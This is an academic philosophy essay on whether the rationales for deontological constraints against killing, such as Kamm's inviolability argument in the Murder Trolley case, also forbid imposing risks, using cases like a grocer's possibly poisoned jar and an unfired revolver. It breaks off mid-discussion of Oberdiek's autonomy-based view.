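# Whether the reasons for constraints on killing also forbid imposing risks

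## What a constraint is and what it means to impose a risk

Many people believe that it is wrong to kill an innocent person even when the killing would save several others. Moral philosophers call such a prohibition a constraint. Theories that contain constraints are deontological, in contrast to consequentialist theories, which tell people to bring about the best result they can. Philosophers have argued for decades about why there should be a constraint on killing, mostly using cases in which the agent knows that the victim will die. Most dangerous conduct, however, such as driving or building, will probably kill nobody but might kill someone. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007, revised December 2024) that deontologists have only recently begun to ask how constraints apply when the outcome is uncertain. The question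 is difficult partly because "constraint", "risk" and "wrong" each have more than one sense.

### "Minimize killings" and "do not kill"

A constraint is a rule that forbids an act even when doing it would prevent more acts of the same kind. A constraint against killing usually recommends the same conduct as a rule to minimize killings, but the two differ when someone can stop two murders only by committing one. The rule to minimize killings then recommends the murder, while the constraint still forbids it.

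Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* (2021) adds that the acts prevented must be "morally comparable" to the act that prevents them. Without this qualification, even classical utilitarianism would contain a constraint. It forbids you to fall short of the greatest possible happiness even to stop two other people from falling short of it, but only because your shortfall would then be bigger than theirs combined. A minimizing violation is an act that breaks a constraint once to prevent several other breaches.

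Constraints need not be absolute. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) note in *Deontological ethics* that Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally ruled out every intentional killing of an innocent person, while other deontologists let a constraint give way when nothing else would avert a catastrophe. They also define a constraint more loosely than Portmore does, as any restriction that may require an agent to forgo the best result and does not stem from a special relationship such as parenthood. A rule that everyone should keep killings to a minimum, however much happiness is lost, meets their definition but not Portmore's. If happiness is the measure of a good result, the rule meets theirs because it sometimes forbids the best result, but it fails Portmore's because it recommends committing one murder to stop two. The choice of definition matters little for killing but a good deal for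 risk.

Most philosophers hold that constraints are agent-relative, a term Derek Parfit introduced in 1984. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Parfit calls a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. McNaughton and Rawling's *Deontology* uses the example of caring for children. On an agent-relative theory, a mother has the aim of caring for her own daughter, and her neighbours have the aim of caring for their own children. If everyone instead shared the single aim that parents look after their children, the mother ought to neglect her daughter when doing so would get three neglectful neighbours to look after their children. Hardly anybody believes that she ought to.

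On the usual view, the constraint against killing has the same form. Hammerton states it as the rule "Each agent should ensure that she does not kill innocent people." But agent-relativity is more puzzling here than it is for duties to family. Preston-Roedder points out in *Civic Trust* (2017) that the constraint does not seem to serve potential victims, who would on balance fare better if people minimized harm. Nor does it serve the agent, since it binds her whatever she cares about.

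Philosophers disagree about how constraints relate to agent-relativity. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that some versions of deontology are agent-neutral, and Hammerton argues against the idea. Whoever is right, whether a rule is a constraint and whether it is agent-relative are different questions.

### Three explanations of the constraint on killing

Philosophers have tried to justify a rule with this odd structure in three ways. Some appeal to the separateness of persons, and say that a gain to one person does not compensate for a loss to another, because no single person has both. Others, above all Frances Kamm, appeal to inviolability, and say that part of a person's moral status is that it is impermissible to harm them in certain ways, even for a greater good. A third group focuses on the agent, and says that people have a special relation to the harm they themselves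 do.

Separateness and inviolability are victim-focused rationales because both explain the constraint by what is true of the person who would be harmed. The appeal to the agent's special relation is agent-focused. According to a review of Kamm's *Intricate Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, inviolability is a status that depends on what it is permissible to do to people and does not change with what actually happens to them.

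A victim-focused rationale does not automatically yield an agent-relative rule. Alexander and Moore describe the difficulty, known as the paradox of deontology, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If John's right matters because of what John is, then Mary's and Susan's rights matter just as much, and it is hard to see why nobody may violate John's right in order to protect theirs.

### Three kinds of probability

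To impose a risk on people is to do something that might harm them, and "might" is ambiguous. Suppose a grocer has a crate of a hundred jars of preserved mushrooms and has read a food inspector's letter stating that exactly one jar contains a lethal toxin and that nobody can tell which. The grocer has no good reason to doubt the letter, but thinks inspectors exaggerate and sells a jar to a customer, who eats the mushrooms that evening.

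The evidential probability of the customer's death is its likelihood given the grocer's evidence at the time of the sale, which is one in a hundred. The subjective probability is the grocer's own degree of belief that the customer will die, which is close to zero. The objective probability is a fact about the world that would stay the same even if we knew everything. Portmore describes it as the percentage of the time an event would occur under identical causal circumstances. If the sale were repeated many times with the same jar, the customer would die every time or never, so the objective probability here is almost exactly one or zero.

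Writers do not all use these labels in the same way. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe classes John Oberdiek's account as "subjective", though it rests on the evidence a reasonable person would use and draws on objective probabilities where they are available. That account is much closer to the evidential sense than to the grocer's private conviction.

Evidential probability is the natural choice for deciding what to do. In *Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling borrow an example from Donald Regan. You can take a gamble with an even chance of producing zero or ten units of good, or an option sure to produce nine. Unknown to you, the gamble would produce ten, so in hindsight it was the better act. But on what you know, its expected value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, so you ought to take the nine. Portmore uses objective probabilities because he is asking what is permissible given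 the facts, known or unknown. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, prefers the evidential reading. On the objective reading, a grocer who happens to pick a clean jar has imposed no risk, which seems to excuse the grocer on a technicality.

Even the evidential reading does not by itself imply that the size of the number settles what one may do. In *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, Burri (2022) observes that many moral theories make this further claim and argues that they should rely on it less.

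### Before and after the outcome

Suppose the jar was clean, and the customer enjoys the mushrooms and never hears of the letter. This is a case of pure risk, meaning a risk that never turns into harm and that the person exposed never learns of. The second condition matters because fear is itself bad for people. Anyone who thinks imposing a risk can be wrong in itself, and not merely because of the death or distress that may follow, must be able to say what is wrong in a case like this.

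Suppose the grocer sells all hundred jars, each to a different customer. Ex ante, that is, judged by people's prospects before the outcome is known, each customer faces a one-in-a-hundred chance of death. Ex post, judged by how each person ends up, one customer is dead and ninety-nine are unharmed. Smith notes that on some theories, each customer's complaint should be measured ex ante, so a lower probability of harm makes the complaint weaker. On an ex post theory, the relevant complaint is that of the customer who dies.

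The grocer's conduct is the same under both descriptions, and it is easy to confuse them. Fried, in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2015), thinks that legal theorists have done so. Fried argues that, among acts that could harm somebody, whether harm results cannot distinguish good risk-taking from bad, and that people who believe it can are confusing the ex ante view with the ex post one.

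### Harming, wronging and infringing a right

The customer with the clean jar is no worse off than before, so on an ordinary understanding the grocer has not harmed her. She could still say that the grocer had no business gambling with her life. If she is right, the grocer has wronged her, that is, violated a duty owed to her. Harming and wronging can each happen without the other. Someone who secretly reads your diary and puts it back wrongs you but may not harm you, while a baker who opens a better shop across the road harms the old baker without wronging anyone. Smith treats pure risk like the diary case, as an infringement of a right without a harm, though he acknowledges that some philosophers count the exposure itself as a harm because they think it frustrates a person's interests or diminishes their autonomy.

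Infringing a right is also different from acting wrongly. The distinction comes from Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977). In her example, a child will die without a drug, and the only supply within reach is yours, in a locked box on your back porch. You are out of town and cannot give permission. Thomson holds that we may break the box open and give the child the drug. In doing so we infringe your rights, because we bring about what you had a right that we not bring about. We would violate your rights only if we also acted wrongly, and we do not.

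Thomson answers two objections to this. The first is that breaking the box is wrong but excusable. But an excuse needs something like rage or panic, and we might break the box calmly, after weighing everything that matters. A bystander who told us that we ought not to go ahead would also be saying something false. The second objection is that you never had a right to the box in these circumstances, because your right had a built-in exception for dying children. Then it is hard to explain why we must at least offer to pay for the box and the drug afterwards. The argument from payment seems stronger, since it identifies an effect that the infringed right still has after the emergency is over. Rights also differ in stringency, and Thomson adds that we could not go ahead if saving the child required killing you.

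Portmore applies the terms to constraints, so that an agent infringes a constraint by doing an act of the type it bars, and violates it only if doing so is also wrong. The phrase "minimizing violation" does not follow this usage, since people disagree about whether such an act is a violation in Thomson's sense. The terms also apply to risk. Smith discusses the view, which David McCarthy defends, that any imposition of risk infringes a right, including the minute risk of burning down a neighbour's house by making toast. On that view, people constantly infringe one another's rights, mostly without violating them. Smith finds it jarring that a right could be so weak that a wish for toast outweighs it.

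### Three questions about imposing risk

With these terms in hand, it is possible to pull apart three questions that are easy to run together.

1. Is there any constraint against imposing risk, at least in McNaughton and Rawling's loose sense? In other words, is it ever wrong to expose someone to a risk even though doing so has the best expected result for people's welfare overall?
2. Is that constraint agent-relative, as the constraint against killing is? If so, it forbids a person to impose one risk even to stop several other people from imposing comparable ones.
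3. Does the same rationale support both constraints?

A constraint on killing can cover every level of risk. Portmore sketches a rule on which nobody may take more than a probability *n* of murdering someone in order to save fewer than *n* × 1,000 lives, as a way to specify a limited degree of inviolability. In his example, Paola can spin a wheel that is certain to save 499 people and has a 0.5 chance of killing Aditya, an innocent bystander. The rule requires at least 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 lives, so she may not spin it. She also may not spin it if it would instead stop five other people from each taking a 0.5 chance of killing a different victim, since that would save only 2.5 lives on average.

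Portmore also describes an alternative, which is to give people the aim of minimizing such risks and to let other aims sometimes outweigh it. If everybody shares that aim, there can be a constraint on risk in the loose sense that is not agent-relative. For example, the residents of a valley might value being safe from risks imposed by strangers, whether or not those risks lead to harm. They hold that everyone should keep the number of such risks down, even if this somewhat reduces welfare. So they refuse to let in a chemical plant that would put a hundred of them at a small risk of death, although its medicines would probably save slightly more people elsewhere. That is a constraint on risk in the loose sense. Now suppose five lorry drivers are each about to expose one resident to a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, and a warden can stop them only by opening a sluice that exposes one other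 resident to the same chance. Under the valley's rule, the warden should open it, so the constraint is not agent-relative. Its rationale is a shared interest in safety, which five exposures damage more than one does, and this rationale does not depend on separateness, inviolability or the warden's relation to his own acts. The same residents can consistently believe that the warden may not kill one of them to stop five murders.

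A consequentialist who counted safety from gambles as a good worth promoting could also accept the valley's rule. So agreeing that there is some constraint on risk, in the loose sense, commits a person to very little.

Some published views are similarly mixed. Preston-Roedder defends an agent-relative constraint against intending harm, but doesn't object to police officers endangering bystanders in a high-speed chase after a violent criminal, provided the risk is "proportional" to the good they reasonably expect to do. The danger to bystanders is a reason against the chase, but a large enough benefit outweighs it. Whether this amounts to a constraint on risk depends on what proportionality requires. If the expected good only has to exceed the expected harm, the officers are just weighing one against the other. If it has to exceed the harm by a wide margin, they must sometimes abandon a chase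 that would on balance have prevented injuries.

The least settled question is whether constraints on killing and on imposing risk have a common rationale. Smith argues at length for a right against being put at risk but leaves its foundation largely open, apart from a speculative remark about the limits of our responsibility for what our actions cause. In *One by one*, a doctoral thesis on the separateness of persons, Steuwer offers a theory of risk on which people's complaints weaken as the objective probability of harm falls, and an agent-based justification for constraints. Both draw on the same understanding of what it is for persons to be separate, but Steuwer still needs a different argument for each.

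## Killing one person to stop five murders

A killer has tied five people to a trolley track and sent a runaway trolley towards them. You are standing on a bridge over the track, next to a very large man. If you do nothing, the trolley will kill the five. If you push the man off the bridge, he will die, but his body will stop the trolley before it reaches the five. Burri (2016), in *Personal sovereignty and our moral rights to non-interference*, calls this the Murder Trolley Case and adapts it from earlier examples by Judith Thomson and Frances Kamm.

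Most people think that you may not push him. Burri cites a survey by the psychologist Marc Hauser and his colleagues, who told their subjects that five people were on the track but not how they had got there. Burri agrees with Thomson and Kamm that pushing the man seems just as wrong whether a killer is involved or the five got stuck by accident.

The killer makes a difference to the argument. If the five were on the track by accident, someone who refused to push could say that killing is worse than letting an accident happen. But here the five deaths would be deliberate killings too. Whatever makes killing the man so terrible seems to apply equally to each killing you could prevent.

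### The paradox of deontology

Robert Nozick raised the problem in 1974. A natural explanation of the right not to be killed is that killings are bad and ought not to happen. But then you should presumably make sure that as few happen as possible, which means pushing the man. A right that forbids you to push him seems to defeat its own purpose, which makes deontology look paradoxical.

One way to defend constraints is to deny that people who believe in a constraint must want as few breaches of it as possible. Lippert-Rasmussen (1999) argues along these lines in *In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?* On this view, a constraint against harming innocent people does not give you the goal of minimizing the number harmed, so you are not irrational if you don't pursue it.

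In an interview published as *Frances Kamm*, Voorhoeve (2009) put a related idea to Kamm, that rights might be like friendship. Caring about friendship doesn't mean wanting as many friendships as possible, and somebody who dropped one demanding friend to make time for two new ones would not seem to care about friendship deeply. Kamm thought rights were different. Suppose one person in one place and five in another are about to suffer the same rights violation, and you can rescue either the one or the five without mistreating anybody. You should rescue the five. So the number of violations does matter, and a defender of constraints has to explain why it stops being decisive when the rescue involves pushing someone off a bridge.

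Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, thinks there are two puzzles here. The "rationality paradox" is that whatever makes killing wrong seems to make fewer killings better than more. To escape it, you need something valuable that you can't get more of by minimizing killings. This leads to the "value paradox", which is that when five people are about to die, it seems morally inappropriate to be concerned with anything else. Bruns believes earlier solutions failed because they addressed only the first puzzle. This division helps in judging Kamm's answer, which is much more convincing on the first puzzle than on the second.

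### What a permission to push would mean

Kamm told Voorhoeve that when she started working on the problem, most philosophers tried to solve it by appealing to the agent. If you push the man, you are the one who kills, and if you don't, someone else is. She gave up this approach because it seemed to her equally wrong to kill one person to stop a bomb you had set yourself. So she looked at the potential victims instead, and asked what it would imply about them if you were allowed to push. Her argument can be set out in five steps.

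1. Inviolability is a part of moral status that comes in degrees. The fewer the purposes for which others may harm you without your consent, the more inviolable you are.
2. Suppose you may push the man in order to stop the five murders. Nothing is special about him except his size and where he is standing. You may push him because he is a person whose death would prevent five murders, and that could be true of anyone.
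3. The permission therefore applies to everybody. It makes the man more violable, but also each of the five, and everyone who has never been near the track.
4. Now suppose you may not push him. The killer murders the five and wrongs every one of them. But they are still people whom it is wrong to kill, even in order to stop several murders.
5. So if pushing is wrong, all six people have the higher status, including the five who die. If pushing is permissible, none of them has it, including the five who survive.

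The third step is the surprising one, because it means that the five are less inviolable under the rule that would save their lives. Woollard (2008) explains why in *Intricate Ethics and Inviolability*, a discussion of one of Kamm's books. The man and the five have the same protections as persons, so if he lacks one, they lack it too.

This doesn't imply that the deaths of the five are acceptable. Kamm acknowledges that the constraint stops us from saving more lives and preventing more wrongs. Burri compares the situation to an exam that you can now pass only by cheating. You must not cheat, but that doesn't mean it was fine not to study. Likewise, the killer should never have tied anyone to the track, even if you may not use the only remaining way to stop him.

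### Disregarding a status and lowering it

This argument depends on the difference between what happens to people and what it is permissible to do to them. The killer disregards the moral status of the five by treating them in a way that it forbids, but he doesn't lower it. To lower it, he would have to make it permissible to kill them, and killing them doesn't make it permissible.

Bruns explains the point by contrasting inviolability with freedom. If somebody locks you in a room, you are no longer free, because freedom is a condition that you can be in at one time and not at another. But nobody can make you violable by violating you. Similarly, suffering torture is a different misfortune from being the sort of being whom it is permissible to torture, and someone could have the second misfortune all their life without ever being tortured.

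So there are four possibilities in the Murder Trolley, depending on what is permissible and on what you do.

| | You push the man | You do not push him |
|---|---|---|
| **Pushing is wrong** | One person dies. You disregard his status, but all six keep the higher status. | Five people die. The killer disregards their status, but all six keep the higher status. |
| **Pushing is permissible** | One person dies. You do not disregard his status, but all six have the lower status. | Five people die. The killer disregards their status, and all six have the lower status. |

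The status of the six is the same across each row. It depends on whether pushing is permissible, not on whether you push. That is how Kamm escapes the charge that the constraint defeats its own purpose. The murders don't destroy anyone's inviolability, so you can't preserve any by preventing them. If they did, you could preserve five people's inviolability by destroying one person's, and it would be hard to see why you shouldn't. Saving four more lives on balance is an excellent reason to push, but it is a different kind of reason from preserving inviolability.

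A person's status can go down in the ordinary sense of becoming lower than it was before. Burri thinks this happens to the killer. By attacking the five, he makes himself liable to defensive force, so you may now do things to him that would have been impermissible yesterday. Even here, the change is in what people may do to him, not in what anyone has done to him.

When Kamm says that a permission to push would lower everyone's status, however, she is comparing two views about what morality allows, not describing an event. If you may push the man, then people never had the higher status, so they didn't lose it when he stepped onto the bridge. Nor could people acquire the status by deciding to respect it. McNaughton and Rawling (1998) insist in *On Defending Deontology* that people can choose whether to respect a constraint but cannot create one by accepting it or abolish it by ignoring it.

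Woollard distinguishes a weaker and a stronger conclusion that one might draw from Kamm's argument. The weaker conclusion is that a constraint can be based on facts about the victim without requiring us to minimize violations of it. Woollard thinks Kamm has established this, and the table above supports her view. The stronger conclusion is that the idea of inviolability gives us a reason to believe that such a constraint exists. Most of the objections are to the stronger conclusion.

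### Why people might have this status

Kamm admits she doesn't know which feature of people makes them inviolable. She suspects it has to do with their being rational. When Voorhoeve pressed her, she said she must have the right conception of the person, since she has the intuitions that express it, but that she hasn't yet managed to put it into words.

In a 1989 passage that Burri quotes, Warren Quinn says that a person's body and mind are parts or aspects of the person, and that it is therefore fitting for people to have "primary say" over what may be done to them. He does not justify this arrangement by claiming that it is best for human welfare overall. To permit killing or injuring somebody whenever that was collectively best, he says, would be to regard that person as "a cell in the collective whole" and not as a being in his own right. On this view, if you push the man off the bridge,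 you make a decision that was his to make.

Primary say need not be absolute. Kamm points out that people also have feelings and care whether they live or die. Burri takes this to mean that the number of deaths matters as well as who decides. She thinks that who decides matters more in the Murder Trolley, but it might not if the man's death would save a thousand people. So the status Kamm describes is high but not the highest possible.

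Thomas Nagel makes a bolder argument than Quinn. In *The Value of Inviolability* (2008) he tries to show why the correct morality includes rights not to be violated, sacrificed or used in certain ways, even for valuable ends. According to McNaughton and Rawling, he argued in a 1995 article that it is bad for people to suffer certain harms, but that if it were also permissible to harm them in those ways, this would be "an additional and independent evil". People would therefore be worse off without rights, even if they were treated exactly the same, and Nagel concludes that they do have rights. He thinks the status of having rights is worth having even if it makes people somewhat more likely to come to harm.

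Nagel admits that it is odd to argue that something is true because it would be better if it were true, but he suggests that such an argument may have a place in ethics. McNaughton and Rawling disagree. They note that the absence of suffering would be good, yet people suffer. They also doubt that a world without rights would be worse for the people in it. On Nagel's account, people would lack rights only if inviolability had no value, and then it is hard to see what they would be missing. There might even be less killing in such a world, because decent people would be free to do more to stop murderers.

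These criticisms seem right, and one of Kamm's own replies supports them. Most people think you may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side-track, where it will kill one. Voorhoeve asked Kamm why we shouldn't give ourselves an even higher status by making that impermissible too. She answered that nobody gives people their status, and that whether they have it depends on what they are. But if the value of being inviolable were good evidence that people are inviolable, as Nagel suggests, it would also be some evidence that turning the trolley is wrong. Kamm sometimes comes close to arguing as Nagel does. Lippert-Rasmussen quotes passages in which she says that inviolability is itself a benefit to people, and that the world is in a sense a better place for having more important creatures in it.

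McNaughton and Rawling prefer to treat the constraint as basic, following the early twentieth-century British philosopher W. D. Ross. On their view, other people simply have a claim on you not to be killed, and nothing deeper explains why. They add that consequentialists also have no deeper explanation of why increasing the amount of good should be the only thing that matters. This is a fair reply to a consequentialist, but treating the constraint as basic does not help someone who wants to know how far it extends, because a basic claim provides no rationale to apply to new cases.

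### Kagan on saveability

Shelly Kagan accepts that your status is higher if others may do less to you for the sake of the greater good. But he points out that your status also seems higher if others may do more to save you. In the Murder Trolley, if pushing the man is wrong, everyone is more inviolable but less "saveable" than if pushing him is permissible. Why should being more inviolable and less saveable give people more dignity?

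Suppose, for illustration, that the reason against killing the man has a weight of 12 and the reason to save each person on the track has a weight of 2. The five reasons to save add up to 10, so you may not push him. If each had a weight of 3, they would add up to 15, and you could push him. The man would then have less protection, but others would have a stronger reason to save any person's life.

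Kamm replies that if it were permissible to kill one person to save a group, the group's size would explain why. To find out how saveable an individual is, you have to ask what others may do for that person alone. For example, you could ask how large a loss, short of death, you may impose on a bystander to save one swimmer from drowning. The answer doesn't depend on what you may do for five people or a thousand. She gives Voorhoeve the example of a valuable jug in a house full of knick-knacks. You might sacrifice the jug to save a great many of them, but that wouldn't show that any single knick-knack had a high status.

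Voorhoeve objected that the number of knick-knacks it would take does seem to indicate something about the value of each one. He added that he would seem more inviolable if it took more than twenty lives to override his right not to be killed than if it took only two. Kamm answered that this isn't straightforward. On Thomson's view, for example, you should compare the right-holder's loss with each other person's loss, one at a time, and how violable a right is depends on how bad a single other person's fate would have to be to override it.

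This answer creates a problem for Kamm. Hardly anyone thinks you may push the man to save one person, but the proposal was that you may push him because doing so saves five. If numbers have no bearing on how saveable a person is, then by the same reasoning they have no bearing on how violable a person is, and a permission to kill one person to save five would leave everyone's inviolability unchanged. Kamm needs numbers to count toward inviolability but not toward saveability, and it isn't clear what justifies the difference.

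Woollard also challenges the reply by constructing a rule that protects people as individuals and still requires you to save the greater number. Her rule, Save, forbids anyone to kill people or let them die, with two exceptions. One is that preventing the deaths would demand too great a sacrifice from the agent. The other is that at least as many people of equal status will be killed or left to die whatever the agent does instead. Under Save you may not leave the five on the track, since only one person dies if you push. Save also has the same structure that Kamm admires in her own constraint, because if it were permissible to abandon the five, nobody would have the protection that Save describes, including people who never need rescuing. Kamm would have to show that protection from being killed reflects a person's worth better than protection from being left to die, and Woollard finds nothing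 in the logic of inviolability that shows this.

### Incomplete or circular

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen makes a more general objection that does not depend on saveability. A person's moral status might have several ingredients, such as how rarely others are permitted to harm them and how rarely others are permitted to stand by while they come to harm. If so, a permission to kill one person to stop five murders would reduce the first ingredient but might increase another, so people's overall status need not fall. Kamm's explanation is therefore at best incomplete.

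Kamm could reply that human worth depends on this one ingredient and that nothing else could make up for its loss. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that this reply begs the question, because someone who isn't already convinced that pushing the man is wrong has no reason to believe it.

Lippert-Rasmussen makes two further points in his 1999 article. First, Kamm says that if people could permissibly harm one another, they would rank lower on a scale of significance that already places lions below persons. But suppose you may kill one person to save five people, and still may not kill anybody to save any number of lions. People then keep the same rank as before, above lions. To say that their significance has fallen, Kamm must be able to measure the distances between ranks as well as their order, and Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that our intuitions about moral status are that precise. Second, if people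 are inviolable because they have a rational will, one-year-old children may not be inviolable, and few defenders of constraints would want to say that.

Bruns responds to the difficulties of measuring inviolability by no longer treating it as only a matter of degree. He calls a being "hyperinviolable" if it is wrong to harm it in certain ways even to protect a greater number of its kind from the same harm, and he reserves the term for beings who can be wronged. A being either has this status or doesn't, so no scale is needed. This states the view more neatly, but naming the one person's claim not to be killed will not persuade a sceptic who thinks the five have an equally important claim to be saved.

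### Otsuka on the right to be defended

If people have primary say over their own bodies and minds, they are in a sense sovereign over them. Otsuka (2011), in *Are deontological constraints irrational?*, uses this idea against Kamm. As Burri explains his objection, being sovereign involves a right to resist interference as well as others being forbidden to interfere. She imagines someone who shoves and punches a man called Bob, in a world where neither Bob nor any bystander has the right to fight back. Hitting Bob could still be wrong, much as trampling a beautiful flower is wrong, but it would be strange to call him sovereign.

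So far Burri agrees. But Otsuka then suggests that you become more sovereign if you, or people acting for you, may also use innocent bystanders to protect you. If pushing the man is permissible, everyone has one more way to enforce their right not to be murdered. Otsuka gives inviolability slightly more weight than enforceability, so a permission to kill one bystander to protect one person would make people less sovereign overall. But a permission to maim a bystander to save someone else from being killed would make them more sovereign, and Burri takes Otsuka to think the same about killing one bystander to save several people. If Otsuka is right, anyone who values sovereignty should favour pushing.

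Burri replies by comparing people to sovereign states. A country under attack may fight the attacker, but Hugo Grotius held in 1625 that it may not force a neutral country into the war, and according to Burri later writers agreed. If it could take what it needed from a neutral neighbour, the neighbour would lose exclusive authority over its own territory, which is the main part of sovereignty. A right to fight attackers doesn't cause this problem, because an attacker chooses to put its own authority at risk. The large man has made no such choice, so a permission to push him takes away some of his authority over himself, and some of everyone else's authority over themselves. Burri thinks this cannot make people more sovereign.

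Burri seems right about what sovereignty is. But as she acknowledges, a similar objection remains. People value sovereignty because they want to run their own lives, and for that their rights must be effective, since a murderer takes away all his victims' future choices. Burri accepts that you may step on a bystander's toes to save five people from a murderer, partly for the sake of the five's autonomy, so she has to explain why you may not push the man off the bridge for the same reason. She answers that the idea that it is wrong to treat people in certain ways, to some extent regardless of the consequences, is appealing in its own right and fits our judgment about the case. That is a reasonable way to defend a moral view, but it means that the judgment about the bridge supports the theory at least as much as the theory supports the judgment.

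### Whether the victims have reason to care

The last objection is that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't seem to matter to the people whose lives are at stake. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay from the blog Hands and Cities, develops this objection with a different pair of cases. Maria is driving to hospital and will die if she arrives late. In one case, Wilfred is lying injured at the roadside and will die unless she stops to help. In the other, he is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can get across only by running him over. Many people think that Maria may drive past the injured Wilfred but must give up her own life rather than run him over. But Wilfred cares about losing his life, his family and everything else he loves, not about whether someone kills him or lets him die, so it seems strange that Maria has to die for the sake of that distinction.

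The essay briefly extends this complaint to the paradox of deontology. Constraints ought to protect something that potential victims have reason to care about, and the five on the track have the same interests as the man on the bridge. An interest in not being wronged does not set him apart, since the killer in the Murder Trolley wrongs the five too. Appealing to that interest is also circular, as the essay argues in Wilfred's case, because the question was why killing Wilfred would wrong him when letting him die would not.

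On Kamm's account, the two sides differ only in whether pushing is permitted. So the question is whether people have reason to care whether others are permitted to push them. Burri thinks they do, because rational beings value having authority over themselves regardless of how it affects their welfare. This is believable up to a point. But Bruns's value paradox is most troubling here, because it is hard to imagine one of the five, with the trolley approaching, caring more about this authority than about staying alive.

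Kamm doesn't have to claim that the five would care more about their status than about their lives. As Woollard explains, Kamm thinks a right's main function is to reflect its holder's worth, not to protect their interests. So the disagreement is about whether you can owe a person something that isn't ultimately for their good or anyone else's. If you can, the status of the man on the bridge may be a reason not to push him, even though it gives the five nothing they would choose over their lives. The essay calls such a morality objectionably alienated from what people actually care about, but someone who shares Quinn's sense that being available for use is an indignity probably won't find it alien.

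Both sides in these disputes assume that the man will die if you push him and that the five will die if you don't. Kamm believes that a permission to kill would make everyone more violable, and she reaches that conclusion without considering acts that would probably leave the man unharmed.

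## A revolver aimed at a sleeping stranger that does not fire

On a night train, a man puts one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at Ines, a stranger asleep across the aisle, and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire. He gets off at the next stop and never does it again. Ines wakes up at the end of the line and never learns what happened. A year earlier, the man had done the same thing to another sleeping passenger, Tomas, and the gun had fired.

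The man treated Ines and Tomas the same way, with the same odds and for the same thrill. But Tomas was shot and lost the rest of his life, while Ines's life went on exactly as it would have if the man had left her alone. Almost everyone thinks he acted wrongly on both nights. It is harder to say whether Ines has a complaint and, if so, whether it is the same kind that Tomas would have.

In *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, Bowen (2022) discusses a similar case in which a woman plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. He notes that moral theory would be simpler if the danger itself harmed the sleeper. John Stuart Mill thought that society may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Many philosophers measure the strength of a right by how much harm its holder would suffer if someone violated it, which is why your right against torture is stronger than your right against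 a slap. Most also think that defensive force must be proportionate to the harm it averts. If the man did not harm Ines, none of these ideas can explain on its own why another passenger may knock the gun out of his hand.

### Risk as a harm in itself

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that risk can be a harm even when the risked outcome never occurs. As Rowe explains her argument, people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and anyone who imposes such a risk damages that interest. Other things being equal, people prefer not to face a chance of harm, and thwarting that preference is bad for them.

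Whether this works depends on what harm is. Bowen uses a standard account, on which an event harms you if it leaves you worse off, all things considered, than you would have been without it. Ines has every experience she would have had anyway. But some philosophers think people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want, and on that theory Ines is worse off, because she doesn't want anyone to gamble with her life. It doesn't matter that she was asleep, because Bowen counts the desires she would report if asked.

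Critics such as Stephen Perry and John Oberdiek have argued that this fails whichever desires we count. Actual desires are a poor guide to what is good for people. In Bowen's example, someone wants a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Counting the desires Ines would have if she knew all the facts doesn't work either, because she would then know that the chamber was empty and have nothing to object to.

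Bowen thinks Finkelstein can escape this dilemma. The pie may be good for the man in one respect but bad for him overall, because an allergic reaction frustrates many of his other desires. And we can ask what Ines would want if she knew everything about the odds but not where the cylinder had stopped. Zhou's *Undesirably risky affairs* also defends the claim that unwanted risks can harm people. But Bowen himself concludes that risk is either never harmful or harmful in only a small fraction of the cases where it matters morally. If so, harm cannot be why it matters.

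Rowe asks when the harm of being put at risk is supposed to happen. He imagines a machine that tumbles twenty lottery balls and fires a gun at Adam, who is sitting unawares on a park bench, if ball 13 comes out. Building the machine doesn't harm Adam, since there is no risk until somebody turns it on. Once a ball has come out, the outcome is settled and no risk remains. Any harm from the risk must therefore happen while the balls are tumbling. But if a perfect predictor told a guardian of Adam's interests during that time that ball 13 would not come out, the guardian would pay nothing to stop the machine, which is strange if the risk is already harming Adam. Likewise, a guardian who could see the empty chamber would pay nothing to stop the man on the train from pulling the trigger.

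Finkelstein could reply that the guardian should care about all of Ines's wishes, including her wish that nobody gamble with her life. A guardian might pay something to stop a stranger from reading her diary, even if nothing would come of it. The reply is fair, but it changes what the harm is. Suppose there was no gunman on the train, but a heavy case on the rack above Ines had a one-in-six chance of falling and killing her that night. It did not fall. The case frustrated her desire for safety as much as the revolver did, and Bowen's account allows that objects, as well as people, can cause harm. Yet it is hard to believe that the case made her life go worse. If the gunman harmed her and the case did not, the desire he frustrated must be a desire that nobody treat her life as a toy. But then the harm depends on his having wronged her, so it cannot explain what was wrong with his act.

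Adriana Placani accepts that order of explanation. As Rowe reports her view, someone who aims to harm a person without her consent violates her inherent worth, which sets back an interest in dignity and so harms her. Rowe answers with a case in which Beth loads a revolver with a blank that she reasonably believes is a bullet, then pulls the trigger on Adam. Adam is in no danger, but Beth insults his dignity just as much as she would with a real bullet. So even if the insult is a harm, the risk does not make it one.

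Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, argues more moderately that a risk is not itself a loss of wellbeing but can lead to one, for example by causing distress. In a narrow range of cases, this explains why imposing the risk is wrong. Ines's case is outside that range because the man got off the train and nobody told her what had happened.

### A smaller set of safe options

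Oberdiek criticizes Finkelstein's argument but thinks, for a different reason, that risk can be a harm. He starts from Joseph Raz's idea that people are autonomous only if they have enough acceptable options to choose from. If Beth lays a trap on a path, Adam loses the option of using the path safely, even if he never sets foot on it. Oberdiek calls this harm "non-material" because it need not affect Adam's body or experiences.

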